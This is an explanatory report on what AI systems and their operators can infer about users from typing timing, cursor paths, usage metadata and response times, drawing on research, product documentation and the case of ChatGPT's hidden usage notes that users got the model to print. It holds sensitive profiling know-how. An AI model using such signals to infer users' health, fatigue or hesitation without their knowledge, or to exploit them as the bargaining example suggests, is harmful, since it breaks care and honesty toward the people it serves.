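# What AI systems can infer about users from interaction timing and behavioural traces

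## What typing, timing and cursor traces contain

A behavioural trace is a record of how a person used a device, rather than of what they wrote or chose. It can include when each key went down and came up, where the pointer travelled, what the person corrected and how long they waited before answering. Everyone who types to a chatbot, fills in a form or scrolls through a list produces one, usually without thinking about it. Researchers have tried to infer preference, fatigue, intoxication, cognitive impairment, disability, age and deception from such traces, with very uneven success. An AI assistant that could make these inferences might use them to help a user or to exploit one.

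Keystroke dynamics, the study of the timing pattern of a person's typing, is the oldest branch of the work. Engineers first used it to recognise people. *Keystroke Dynamics Authentication*, a survey chapter, dates the idea to Spillane in 1975 and the first proof that it worked to Gaines and colleagues in 1980. By 1990, Joyce and Gupta were treating the delays between keystrokes as a kind of signature in *Identity authentication based on keystroke latencies*.

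### Raw events

A web browser reports each user action as an event, a time-stamped message that code on the page can read. W3C's *UI Events* (2026), a draft web standard, sets the order of events for a single keystroke. A "keydown" event comes first, then one event just before the text changes and another just after, and finally a "keyup" event when the finger lifts. If the user holds the key down, the browser repeats the keydown event and marks the repeats. An analyst who overlooked the mark would count one long press as several short ones. Other events mark when a text box or window gains or loses focus, meaning that it starts or stops receiving keystrokes.

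W3C's *Pointer Events* (2026) is a standard for how browsers report mouse, pen and touch input to web pages. The data include the pointer's position and, where the hardware can sense them, its pressure, tilt and contact area. Browsers often merge several small movements into one event to keep pace with the screen, but a page can also retrieve the unmerged points. According to the standard's privacy section, a malicious site could use such data to infer whether someone relies on assistive technology. Scrolling also produces events, and a chat program can add its own, such as when a reply appeared and when the user pressed send. A given product may not keep all of these events.

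Typing records can be incomplete. According to the *UI Events* draft, some input devices generate no keyboard events, and an input method editor (software for composing Chinese or Japanese characters from several key presses) may suppress some of these events. Pasted or dictated text can also appear without any key presses.

### From events to features

Analysts usually compute features from the raw list rather than use it directly. The two basic features are hold time, the time between pressing a key and releasing it, and flight time, the time between releasing one key and pressing the next. If someone types three letters, pressing the keys at 0, 180 and 410 milliseconds and releasing them at 95, 270 and 500, the hold times are 95, 90 and 90 milliseconds and the flight times are 85 and 140.

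| Key | Pressed (ms) | Released (ms) | Hold time (ms) | Flight time from the key before (ms) | Press-to-press interval (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 95 | 95 | – | – |
| Second | 180 | 270 | 90 | 85 | 180 |
| Third | 410 | 500 | 90 | 140 | 230 |

Each press-to-press interval is the earlier key's hold time plus the flight time (95 + 85 = 180, and 90 + 140 = 230). The third letter therefore came 50 milliseconds later than the rhythm of the first two would suggest. All of that delay came from the longer flight time, since the hold times hardly changed. Flight time can also be negative, because fast typists often press the next key before releasing the last one. If the second key had gone down at 80 milliseconds, the first flight time would have been −15 milliseconds.

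The same name can refer to different intervals in different studies, which can mislead anyone comparing them. *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2025) counts six timing features for any two consecutive keystrokes, but only three are independent (two hold times and the flight time between them), and the others are sums of those. *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication* (Kaluarachchi, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses "flight time" for all four intervals that span two keys. *A Hybrid CAPTCHA Combining Generative AI with Keystroke Dynamics* (2025) uses the term only for the press-to-press interval, so the flight times in the example would be 180 and 230.

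Corrections and pauses add information that single intervals lack. The correction rate is the share of keystrokes that delete or replace something. A related measure is the total number of keystrokes divided by the number of characters in the final text, so a 40-character message that took 50 keystrokes scores 1.25. A pause is an interval longer than a limit the analyst chooses. Its position matters because pausing after a full stop is more usual than pausing in the middle of a word.

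Response time is the time between a person seeing a question, option or message and answering it. Studies differ on when the answer begins. Suppose a user starts typing 6 seconds after a reply appears and sends their message at 20 seconds. The first 6 seconds contain reading and thinking, and the other 14 contain typing, editing and second thoughts. Focus events can show that the user switched to another window during that time, but the log doesn't show whether they looked up to talk to a colleague.

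A cursor trajectory is the timed path of a pointer or finger. Path length is the sum of the distances between successive recorded points. If a button is 500 pixels away and the pointer travels 600 to reach it, the path is 1.2 times as long as a straight line. The excess may come from a change of mind halfway, an overshoot or a shaky hand. To isolate tremor, an analyst subtracts the smooth aimed movement and measures the size and speed of the remaining back-and-forth motion. This requires more than two recorded points per oscillation, which is why the unmerged pointer data matter.

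Short, An and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone Keystroke Biomarkers as Predictors of Adverse Neuropsychiatric Sequelae After Trauma*, followed 1,072 people for eight weeks after a car crash, an assault or another trauma, using an app that logged typing and scrolling across the whole phone. The logs yielded 41 features, each with 23 statistical summaries, for a total of 943 variables. At the usual significance threshold, about 47 of these would correlate with any given symptom by chance. The researchers corrected for this and confirmed their findings in the second half of the data. However, they had shortlisted variables using the whole sample before splitting it, which weakens the confirmation.

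### Why timing carries information

To type a word, a person has to choose it, recall its spelling, find the keys, move the fingers and check the result. Difficulty with any of these steps can delay the next key press. Nguyen, Leow and Ajilore (2023), in *A Review on Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics as a Digital Biomarker*, argue that efficient typing may depend on attention, perception, language, working memory, long-term memory for facts and cognitive control, as well as motor skill. Their example is a commuter who writes a long message full of hard-to-spell words while navigating public transport. Pointing involves similar steps, from finding the target to correcting the movement as the pointer reaches it.

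The features do not all depend on the same stages of typing. Viviani, Liso and Craighero (2025) explain in *Mobile Typing as a Window into Sensorimotor and Cognitive Function* that short intervals between keys generally reflect practised, automatic typing, while long ones can mark planning or revision. Hold time seems closer to a measure of finger movement alone. One study that Nguyen and colleagues review, of 102 people with multiple sclerosis and 24 without, is consistent with this. The press-to-press interval correlated at −0.53 with the score on a timed symbol-matching test, a common measure of mental speed, while hold time correlated at only −0.29.

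Many different causes can produce the same slow interval, so the interval alone doesn't reveal its cause. Among the trauma survivors, Short and colleagues found that slower typing went with more pain, worse sleep, bodily symptoms, intrusive memories, mental fatigue and constant alertness. Ordinary circumstances can have larger effects than any of these. Viviani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people typed about 50 words a minute with two thumbs and about 36 with one, so someone who picks up a cup of coffee may slow down by more than a quarter. Age, fluency in the language, the size of the keys and the behaviour of autocorrect also affect typing speed. Measuring more features narrows the possible causes somewhat, but seldom to only one. For example, a slowdown confined to technical terms suggests a different cause from a slowdown on every key.

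### Identity, traits and states

An AI system can use the same data to identify who is typing, to infer lasting traits such as age or a motor disorder, or to infer passing states such as tiredness, drunkenness or doubt about one particular question. Traits and states are the subject here.

Identification studies help show how much of a trace comes from personal habit and how much from equipment. Kaluarachchi and colleagues tried to recognise 114 people on a tablet mainly from their typing on a phone, using samples of 150 keystrokes. Even after the system had been trained to adjust for the differences between the two devices, it was wrong in about one case in seven, at the setting where it rejected the right person as often as it accepted an impostor. A program that looked for fatigue could easily mistake changes caused by a new tablet for signs of tiredness.

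In the trauma study, typing was more closely related to pain as a lasting trait than as a passing state. Lasting differences in pain between people correlated with typing speed at roughly 0.22 to 0.26, while changes in pain within the eight weeks correlated with changes in typing at 0.10 or less. A typing measure therefore accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in the trait and at most 1 per cent of the variation in the state.

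A user's state is hard to detect partly because people type so differently. Suppose Ana's press-to-press interval is usually 140 milliseconds and varies by about 10 from day to day, while Ben's is usually 260 and varies by about 30. Tonight Ana averages 180 and Ben 265. Ana still looks quick and Ben slow compared with a population average of 200, but Ana is four times her usual variation away from her own average, while Ben is close to his. A person's own usual behaviour is called a personal baseline, and the difference from it is calculated by subtracting the usual value from today's value and dividing by the usual spread.

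Research on depression suggests that findings about typing speed can depend on which comparison researchers make. *Tapping into truth*, a study of adolescents, describes earlier work that linked worse depressive symptoms to slower typing when researchers followed the same people over time, but found no link when they compared different people. A different team compared adolescents with one another and found a weak association between worse symptoms and faster typing, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

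A baseline requires a history of the user's typing on the same device, so it fails with a new user. If the person was already exhausted or unwell while the system gathered that history, the effects become part of the baseline. For the same reason, a baseline cannot reveal a stable trait such as a steady tremor, because the person never departs from it. Detecting traits requires comparison with other people, which is difficult because normal typing varies widely. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Keystroke Biomarkers in Parkinson's Disease (2026)*, none of the four simple flight-time summaries distinguished patients from healthy people, although average flight time rose with symptom severity among the patients (a correlation of 0.59).

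### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Both are needed to judge a test, because one that flags everyone has perfect sensitivity but no specificity. If a test flags people at random, the two values add up to 1. Short and colleagues report both values for typing and scrolling measures as signs of worsening symptoms. For constant alertness, one measure scored 0.50 on both, and no pair for any symptom added up to more than 1.09. Although every correlation behind these figures was statistically significant, the measures were barely better than chance. The researchers still see promise in them as a first screen.

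AUC is the chance that a test scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It summarises performance across all possible cut-offs, while sensitivity and specificity describe performance at one. None of the three gives the chance that a flagged person has the condition (the positive predictive value), which also depends on how common the condition is. *Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression*, a review of studies that look for depression in device use, lists three studies with AUCs from 0.89 to 0.98 for models that combine several keystroke features. It also lists single timing measures that are linked to depression in opposite directions in different studies, which is a reason to test the combined models on new people before trusting their high AUCs.

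*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) describes a chatbot that estimates how expert a user is on the topic of each query, from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). For every word, the software gave a language model the mean and spread of the key hold time and of four intervals between keys, along with the number of backspaces and the typing speed. It also gave the model ten earlier queries with the users' own ratings of their expertise. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and true values, was 0.40 with text and timing together, 0.49 with text alone and 0.79 with timing alone.

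About half of the 1,270 queries came from people who rated themselves novices, so a program that always answered "novice" would have had an error of about 0.95. Predictions from timing alone had a modestly lower error. Results were best when the ten examples came from the same user. This gain seems to reflect the benefit of a personal baseline, but some of it may have come from the user's earlier self-ratings, which the examples also contained.

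## What AI products record and what reaches the model

A behavioural trace passes through several pieces of software before it can reach an AI model, and most of it is usually lost on the way. The browser or operating system reports events to an application, such as a chat page or phone app, whose code determines what gets recorded. The company that runs the product (the operator) may store the records on its servers and condense them into summaries. Its software then assembles the model's input, which is everything the model works from when it answers.

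Suppose someone types "I can't face work tomorrow" into a chatbot at 1:50 a.m., deletes it, waits 40 seconds and sends "How do I ask for a day off?" instead. The browser reports every key press to the chat page, including the deletions, so the page could record both the abandoned sentence and the wait. A text model normally receives only the finished message, the earlier conversation and the operator's instructions, without the deleted sentence or the wait. It receives the time of night only if the software adds it.

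Operators can easily add behavioural data to the model's input. The ExPerT chatbot, for example, supplied typing statistics to its language model along with the user's text. An operator could also supply coarser data, such as the time of each message. The model could then work out how long a user took to answer, but not how much of that time they spent reading rather than typing. Over several weeks, message times would also suggest when the user sleeps and works.

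### What assistants log

Many users have time-stamped records of their AI conversations on their own computers. According to IRFlow's forensic tool documentation, *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts*, investigators can collect prompts, replies, session details and timestamps, where available, from the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex and from ChatGPT's desktop app. An AI agent with permission to read the user's files could in principle open these logs too, so it may be able to find a time that is missing from its prompt.

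Some product features depend on what a user does before pressing send. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), suggestions in the Android app's message box change as the user types or deletes text. Some part of the software must therefore process the draft, but this doesn't mean that the chat model receives it or that OpenAI stores it. ChatGPT also turns pasted text longer than 10,000 characters into an attachment, so pasting text instead of typing it can change the form in which it reaches the model.

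An operator can usually connect a trace to a named person. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history among the account information the company collects. A website that records an anonymous visitor's typing has much less information to link it to.

### Usage statistics in ChatGPT's input

In spring 2025, users found that ChatGPT would print hidden notes about them that were included in the model's input. *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025), a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, listed six sections of these notes, including one headed "User Interaction Metadata". Later the same month, the programmer Simon Willison posted the notes about himself on the code-sharing site GitHub as simonw (2025). The security writer Bruce Schneier then reproduced the metadata section in his blog post *What LLMs Know About Their Users*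 (2025).

The section listed Willison's local hour (6), the age of his account (237 weeks), his phone and app version, and the share of his conversations that had used each model. His average message length was 3,957, presumably in characters, and his average "conversation depth" was 2.5. The section also labelled 30 of his last 121 messages "good interaction quality" and 9 "bad", without explaining how ChatGPT's software had judged them. These figures summarise his behaviour and don't include the timing of individual key presses or pauses.

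One line listed Willison as active on 2 days in the last 1 day and 8 days in the last 7. Both figures are one too high, which would happen if the software counted calendar dates in a period that began partway through a day, so they may not be invented.

A printout like this is weaker evidence than a document from the operator, because a model can misquote its own input. Embrace The Red reported that ChatGPT sometimes moved memories from one section to another when printing them. Willison's prompt also named the headings he wanted, which might have led the model to invent text for them. But the earlier blog post had reported the same heading, and a model would be unlikely to guess details such as an app's exact build number. Together, the reports make it very likely that the model received usage statistics in 2025.

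It is less clear whether it still does. Two readers of Schneier's blog reported in June and July 2025 that ChatGPT now refused to print the notes, and one quoted it as calling them "internal notes that help structure my responses". ChatGPT could refuse to print the notes even if OpenAI had kept them. An OpenAI help page lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps as possible sources for ChatGPT's memory. The list doesn't include usage statistics, but it may not be complete. OpenAI has documented a successor to at least one item from the old section. It announced in its release notes for 21 August 2026 that ChatGPT had "a better sense of your local time".

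A model can turn such notes into a profile with little prompting. Another reader of the blog asked ChatGPT what it could infer about his personality from the notes on him, and it gave him scores on five personality traits. He said it was right about his politics and his technical job but wrong about his attention span. His notes covered past conversations as well as usage, so the example doesn't show how much the usage statistics contributed.

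### Voice models

A real-time voice model takes in sound continuously, so its input already includes pauses, restarts and changes of pace, without anyone logging them as separate events. OpenAI says that GPT-Live-1, a model of this kind that it introduced in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time, which makes turn-taking and interruptions feel more natural. To take turns well, a system has to judge whether two seconds of silence mean that the speaker has finished or is looking for a word. In a typed chat, the model normally receives no record of such a pause.

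When a user dictates a message, a separate speech-to-text model transcribes the recording, and the chat model receives the transcript. Unless the transcript marks pauses, the chat model gets no information about them, just as with typed messages.

OpenAI's release notes also describe a simple inference about the user's state. Since August 2026, ChatGPT's mobile apps have been able to recognise when a background voice conversation no longer seems active. The app asks whether the user is still there and ends the session if there is no answer. Estimating tiredness or doubt from the same silences would be much harder, and the release notes do not mention ChatGPT attempting it.

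### Computer History

Computer History, an optional feature of the ChatGPT app for macOS that OpenAI launched on 13 August 2026, records activity beyond the chat window. The events it records include clicks, keystrokes, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*). The feature does not capture screenshots, screen recordings, microphone input or system audio, and it excludes private browsing. It replaced Chronicle, a research preview that relied on screenshots (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS*).

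The app gets its data from the macOS accessibility system, which screen readers and other assistive tools use to read what is on the screen. According to *Dear diary*, a review by the security company Kaspersky, this data includes window titles, blocks of text, the names of the buttons a person clicks, and text as they type it. The feature does not read password fields that show dots in place of characters.

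Vaughan (2026), in *Computer History and the Ambient Memory Pipeline*, traces the data through four stages:

1. The app records events from the programs and websites that the user has allowed.
2. It keeps them in temporary files on the Mac for up to 48 hours.
3. From time to time, it starts a short session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which reads the events and summarises them.
4. It saves the summaries on the Mac as plain-text memory files, which later ChatGPT and Codex sessions can use.

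A model receives the recorded events during the summarising session, but only the summary in a later chat. Vaughan adds that Codex sessions in the terminal (a text window for typing commands) can also use the summaries without separate consent.

In MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History*, the app produced a summary every ten minutes. The example from the reviewer's morning ran to almost 700 words and included the article he was writing and a colleague he had briefly messaged. It also included a screenshot he had queued for upload, with a note that the software had not detected the upload finishing. A later chat could therefore include a task he had started but apparently not finished, which he might not have thought to mention.

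It is less clear whether the files preserve typing rhythm. Kaspersky cites a forensic test in which two hours of normal use produced about 3,500 events, or roughly one every two seconds. If the software logged every key press, someone typing 200 keystrokes a minute would produce that many events in less than 18 minutes, or less than 9 if it also logged every release. This suggests that the software groups typed text into larger events, although the person in the test may have typed very little. None of these accounts of the feature mentions hold times or flight times in the files.

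OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the documentation for the earlier feature, said that the feature's summarising session might process "timing information". This probably meant the times of the screenshots Chronicle worked from. The example from MacStories gives a time to the nearest minute, which is far too coarse for analysing keystroke dynamics. A record at ten-minute intervals could still reveal when someone starts work, how often they switch tasks and whether they were at the computer at 2 a.m.

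OpenAI processes the event files on its own servers. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT can now log your Mac activity in Europe*, the company says it does not keep them afterwards or train models on them. The summaries stay on the Mac, unencrypted, until the user deletes them. When a chat uses a summary, the summary's content goes to OpenAI with the rest of the conversation and may be used for training, depending on the user's settings.

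At launch, the feature was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI opened it to Pro subscribers there a week later, on 20 August. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, the feature is off by default and requires the Memories setting. In business accounts, an administrator must also grant access before an employee can turn it on.

### Recording to detect bots and train models

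Websites can collect finer timing than Computer History is known to keep. In July 2026 Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up other companies' websites, launched a bot detector called Precursor. SC Media's *Cloudflare launches Precursor to track bot behavior throughout browsing sessions* (2026) reports that code in the visitor's browser streams mouse movements, scrolling, typing rhythm and page visibility to Cloudflare's servers throughout a visit. The servers look for inconsistencies, such as a pointer moving on a hidden page or typing when no text box is selected, and give suspicious sessions a running "Bot Score".

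Cloudflare says Precursor records aggregate patterns and does not capture the characters a visitor types. This protects the visitor's text but does less to prevent guesses about the visitor. ExPerT's timing data were also aggregates, and they still carried a little information about expertise. Precursor's stated purpose is to distinguish people from programs, a different task from judging whether a person is tired or unwell. Whether its records could support such a judgement depends on which patterns Cloudflare keeps and for how long.

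Meta tracked its employees' mouse use to train AI. On 23 June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech* that the company was pausing the programme, with no indication of how long the pause would last. Recordings of people pointing and clicking could help a model learn to operate software, and the employee's state of mind is irrelevant to that purpose. But the same cursor movements could also be analysed for tremor or slowness. The security concerns matter because anyone who obtained the recordings could use them for other purposes.

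### Judging satisfaction from logs

Operators have a commercial reason to interpret behaviour, because few users say whether an answer helped them. OpenAI now ranks ChatGPT's plugins partly by whether people keep using them after installation. Search engines have long treated a click followed by a long visit as a sign of success. Some search engines place a generated summary, called an AI overview, above their results, which makes that sign ambiguous. A user who spends a minute on a linked page may be following up an interesting point or looking for something the overview left out.

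Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, tried to resolve such ambiguities with a language model. They used four kinds of behaviour:

- how long, and in the larger dataset how often, the overview was on the screen
- the same measures for the ordinary search results
- which results the user clicked, and for how long
- the user's next query, if they rephrased the first one

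One dataset came from a laboratory study of 31 people and 554 queries. The other held 6,589 queries from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine. In both, users rated their satisfaction with the overview from 1 to 5.

The researchers' system, STaRS, receives the query, the overview, the text of any results the user viewed or clicked, and a written description of each action. It explains what each action suggests and marks it as positive, negative or neutral before predicting a rating. For the commercial data, the researchers also trained the model by rewarding accurate predictions. The reward was 1 minus a quarter of the error, so a prediction of 4 for a true rating of 2 earned 0.5. The model received an additional reward when its interpretation of the most influential actions matched a stronger model's.

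| Method | Correlation with users' ratings, laboratory study | Correlation with users' ratings, commercial logs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule based on clicks and rephrased queries | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Fixed rule based on viewing time | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Best method using only the query and overview | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Best conventional machine-learning method that included behaviour | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| STaRS | 0.41 | 0.46 |

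The fixed rules did worst, which supports the researchers' view that the same action can mean opposite things. In the laboratory study, STaRS and the text-only methods ran on the same language model without extra training. The rise from 0.33 to 0.41 therefore reflects the behavioural data and the step-by-step instructions, though the comparison can't separate their effects. On the commercial logs, STaRS was also trained on 5,271 rated queries, unlike the text-only methods.

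The best correlation, 0.46, accounts for only about 21 per cent of the variation in ratings. On the commercial logs, predictions were off by an average of 1.08 points on the five-point scale. Averaged over the five possible ratings, STaRS identified 29 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a program that always gave the same rating. The ratings also came from people who chose to answer a pop-up question, and these people may differ from those who ignored it. Predictions this rough could help an operator compare two versions of a product across thousands of searches, but they are weak evidence of whether a particular user was satisfied.

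### Who can access which signal

What a party can access depends on its position along the path from the user's device to the model. A device maker's operating system handles every key press before an app receives it, but may not store it. An employer may control both the computer and the account. OpenAI keeps enterprise customers' compliance logs for 30 days, and customers who want them for longer can download them continuously. In the table, "possible" means that the party has the technical means, whether or not it uses them.

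| Party | Key and pointer timing | Times and patterns of use | Pauses in speech | Activity in other apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website, or a security service it uses | Yes, on its own pages; Precursor collects both | Yes, on its own pages | Only with access to the microphone | Normally no |
| Assistant operator | Possible within its own app or page | Yes | Yes, in voice conversations | Only through a feature such as Computer History |
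| The model itself | Normally no, unless the operator adds it | Only what the operator adds, such as the local hour | Yes, if it receives audio directly | Summaries, if the user has turned on such a feature |
| Device maker | Possible | Possible | Possible while the microphone is on | Possible |
| Employer | Possible with monitoring software; Meta tracked mouse use | Possible through monitoring software or account logs | Possible if it records calls | Possible on work computers |

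## Hesitation as evidence of preference and confidence

A choice reveals which option a person prefers, and the response time can add some evidence of how strongly they prefer it. Suppose an assistant asks two users, "Shall I book the 7 a.m. flight?" Both say yes, one after a second and the other after twelve. The slower user may have come close to saying no.

Slow choices also tend to be less settled. *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) describes two datasets in which people faced each decision twice. When people chose between risky options without a time limit, their median response time was 2.36 seconds for choices they later reversed and 1.40 seconds for choices they later repeated. When they chose between earlier and later rewards under a time limit, the medians were closer, at 1.36 seconds for reversed choices and 1.17 seconds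 for repeated ones.

### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s, explains why close decisions take longer. It describes a person who gathers noisy evidence about which of two options is better. The running total of that evidence, W, starts at zero and changes over time:

W(t) = v·t + B(t)

The drift, v, is the difference between the two options' values to that person, and B(t) is random noise that averages zero. The person chooses the first option if W reaches an upper threshold, b, and the second if it reaches −b. When v is large, W moves fairly directly to one threshold. When v is small, W wanders, and the noise may carry it to the wrong one.

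Two formulas follow from this:

- The probability of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)), taking v as positive.
- The mean decision time is (b/v)·tanh(bv), where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. As v approaches zero, the mean time approaches b².

The table applies them to four cases. The time units are arbitrary.

| Threshold (b) | Drift (v) | How often the person chooses the better option | Mean decision time |
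|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 99.97% | 1.00 |

In the first row, the person is almost indifferent, chooses the better option only 60 per cent of the time and takes twice as long as in the second row. The preference is twice as strong in the third row as in the second. That difference would be hard to detect from 100 choices alone, because the person would choose the better option about 98 times in the second row and 100 in the third, but the mean time falls by half. Timing therefore adds most when preferences are strong and the choices are nearly always the same.

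The threshold b represents how much evidence a person wants before deciding. The signal's main weakness, shown in the last row, is that a cautious person with a strong preference (b = 2, v = 2) takes about as long to decide as a hasty person who hardly cares (b = 1, v = 0.2).

One slow "yes" is weak evidence even if the observer knows the threshold. Suppose the threshold b is 1 and the user's preference for "yes" is equally likely to be weak (v = 0.2) or strong (v = 2). A decision takes longer than 1 unit of time about 36 per cent of the time if the preference is weak and 7 per cent if it is strong. A user with a strong preference is also more likely to say "yes", which offsets part of that difference. A slow "yes" therefore makes a weak preference about three times as likely as a strong one, so an observer who concluded that the preference was weak would be wrong about one time in four.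 In practice, the user may also have been reading, talking to someone or making up a lie.

Many answers are much more informative than one. Over 100 comparable decisions, the average time would typically be within 0.08 of its true value for the weak preference and 0.03 for the strong one, while the two averages differ by 0.5. The observer can also directly estimate v/b, the strength of the preference relative to the person's threshold, by counting "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1 and dividing the average answer by the average decision time.

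### Learning one person's preferences

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's choices between pairs of replies. A reward model learns from these choices to score replies, and the assistant then learns to write replies that score well. The standard formula for these choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is the same as the drift-diffusion model's choice formula, so researchers can add response times to the usual approach.

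*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product. The skips alone reveal little about which products a customer mildly dislikes and which they hate, but the speed of each skip may help. The paper's method divides the average choice by the average response time for each question, then uses regression to estimate which product features the person values.

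Researchers tested a method that combines choices with response times in a task where a program had a fixed amount of a person's time to find their favourite option by asking about pairs. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three real datasets and used it to simulate that person's answers. In all three, the program generally made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices than when it used choices alone. It also did better than a choice-only program that concentrated on pairs the person liked almost equally, since that program had to guess which pairs those were and such questions take longer to answer. Because the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model by design, the tests could not show how well the method works for people who don't.

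Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the approach to neural networks and to data in which the program does not choose the questions. They proved that, for simple linear rewards, the error of choice-only learning grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, whereas the error of their method grows only polynomially. Their method minimises the average of

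(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − t·r)²

where Y is the choice (+1 or −1), T the observed time, t the predicted average time, r₀ a rough first estimate of the difference in reward and r the final estimate. The predicted time appears in two terms with opposite signs. If the first estimate is nearly right, those terms almost cancel, so an error in the predicted time does little harm.

In a test on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 examples of generated images, this method had lower error than learning from choices alone. But the researchers took the "true" preferences from an existing scoring model and simulated both the choices and the response times.

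*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) used recorded response times from 42 people who chose between gambles that each offered one of two foods at random. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on data from most of the participants. They then tested whether it could predict the other participants' choices from a few examples, without further training.

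With 16 examples, the model correctly predicted 70.5 per cent of the new people's choices when it had response times and 63.1 per cent when it did not. With only four examples, the figures were 60.5 and 58.1 per cent. An assistant that learned about a new user during a conversation would be doing something similar. However, the model also received the participants' earlier ratings of every food, and an assistant would usually lack that information.

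### A failure on real text

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that relies less on the exact form of the drift-diffusion model. It sorts each person's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the fastest choices the largest difference in score. Because the method uses only the order, it does not have to convert seconds into strength of preference. It also avoids comparing a fast person with a slow one.

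With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched a choice-only model using 61 to 83 per cent as much data. The method was then applied to MultiPref, a real dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared replies to 5,323 prompts, with four workers judging each comparison. Response time was not a useful signal of preference strength in this dataset.

The same method worked when the researchers ranked comparisons by how far the four workers agreed. The reward model then scored 3 percentage points higher than the choice-only model on RewardBench 2, a separate test. The problem seems to lie in the response times rather than the ranking method. The researchers suggest that the cause was the workers' other tasks. Besides choosing a reply, workers had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several qualities and justify their answers, and the recorded time may have included all of this.

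### Recovering an average from anonymous choices

Response times can also correct a bias that occurs when developers pool choices from people who disagree. Suppose three-quarters of the people who label replies slightly prefer reply A (v = 0.5), while the other quarter strongly prefer reply B (v = −3). With b = 1, A wins about 55 per cent of the choices, even though the average v is −0.375, which favours B. This difference is not visible from the choices alone because each choice counts equally, however strong the person's preference.

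*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times can recover the average preference even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. The method gives faster choices more weight. If the decision threshold b is 1, choices made at times 0.25, 0.5 and 1 have weights of about 3, 1 and 0.16. The method counts choices for A as positive and choices for B as negative, then averages the weighted results. This average has no systematic error if the drift-diffusion model holds and everyone has the same threshold. The threshold is unknown, but the method can estimate it from the pattern of the shortest response times.

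One person's weight is not a reliable measure of their preference. The errors cancel out only over many people, so the method can estimate what a group wants without revealing much about any one member.

One study tested whether response times improve estimates of a group's average preferences, using 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. The researchers first estimated each person's preferences from that person's own choices and averaged the results. They then tried to recover this average from anonymous samples, with and without response times. With 5,000 choices, the estimate that used timing had a cosine similarity to the target of about 0.998, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. The estimate from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Timing therefore reduced the angle between the estimate and the target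 from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6. Both estimates were close to the target, so the practical gain in this dataset was small, although it could be larger where people disagree more sharply.

According to Echenique and colleagues, standard datasets for aligning language models do not yet log response times. MultiPref does, but its disappointing result suggests that developers would need to time the choice separately from any other questions.

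### Reading other people's hesitation

People can also use decision times to infer what someone else knows. In *Using Response Times to Infer Others' Private Information* (Frydman and Krajbich, 2022), 72 students played a guessing game in groups of eight. They took turns guessing which of two equally likely answers was right. Each player received a private hint that was correct two-thirds of the time and saw all earlier guesses. A correct guess earned $1.

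A player who follows the majority reveals little about their own hint, because the hint may have agreed with the majority or the player may have ignored it. In the experiment, only 66 per cent of the guesses that followed the majority matched the player's hint. Response times helped to separate the two cases. Players who followed the majority took 1.9 seconds on average when their hint agreed with it and 3.9 seconds when it did not.

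In half the rounds, players could see how long the others had taken to guess. Players whose hint conflicted with the earlier guesses were more likely to trust the hint if the previous player had been slow. Seeing the times did not significantly raise earnings overall, but earnings rose modestly in rounds where the first two players had received wrong hints, which is when a group is most likely to follow a mistake. Players were paid only for their own guesses, so they had no reason to disguise their hesitation.

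Hesitation in bargaining can reveal how much a buyer values an item. In Konovalov and Krajbich's experiments, only the buyer knew what the item was worth to them, and a seller offered a price. If the buyer refused, the seller made one last offer, but any gains from it were worth 20 per cent less to both sides. A buyer who values an item at 60 should find it harder to reject a price of 40 than one who values it at 50, and buyers with higher values did reject more slowly on average. A seller who notices a slow refusal can therefore reduce the price by less.

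The researchers ran two versions:

- In the first, 90 people bargained both with and without the seller being able to see when the buyer decided.
- In the second, 66 people bargained without seeing each other's times. Afterwards, they acted as sellers and saw in writing how long each buyer had taken to refuse. According to Konovalov (2019), in *Response Times in Bargaining*, the bargaining lasted 20 rounds with randomly changing partners, and each decision period lasted a fixed 11 seconds, which hid the buyer's speed.

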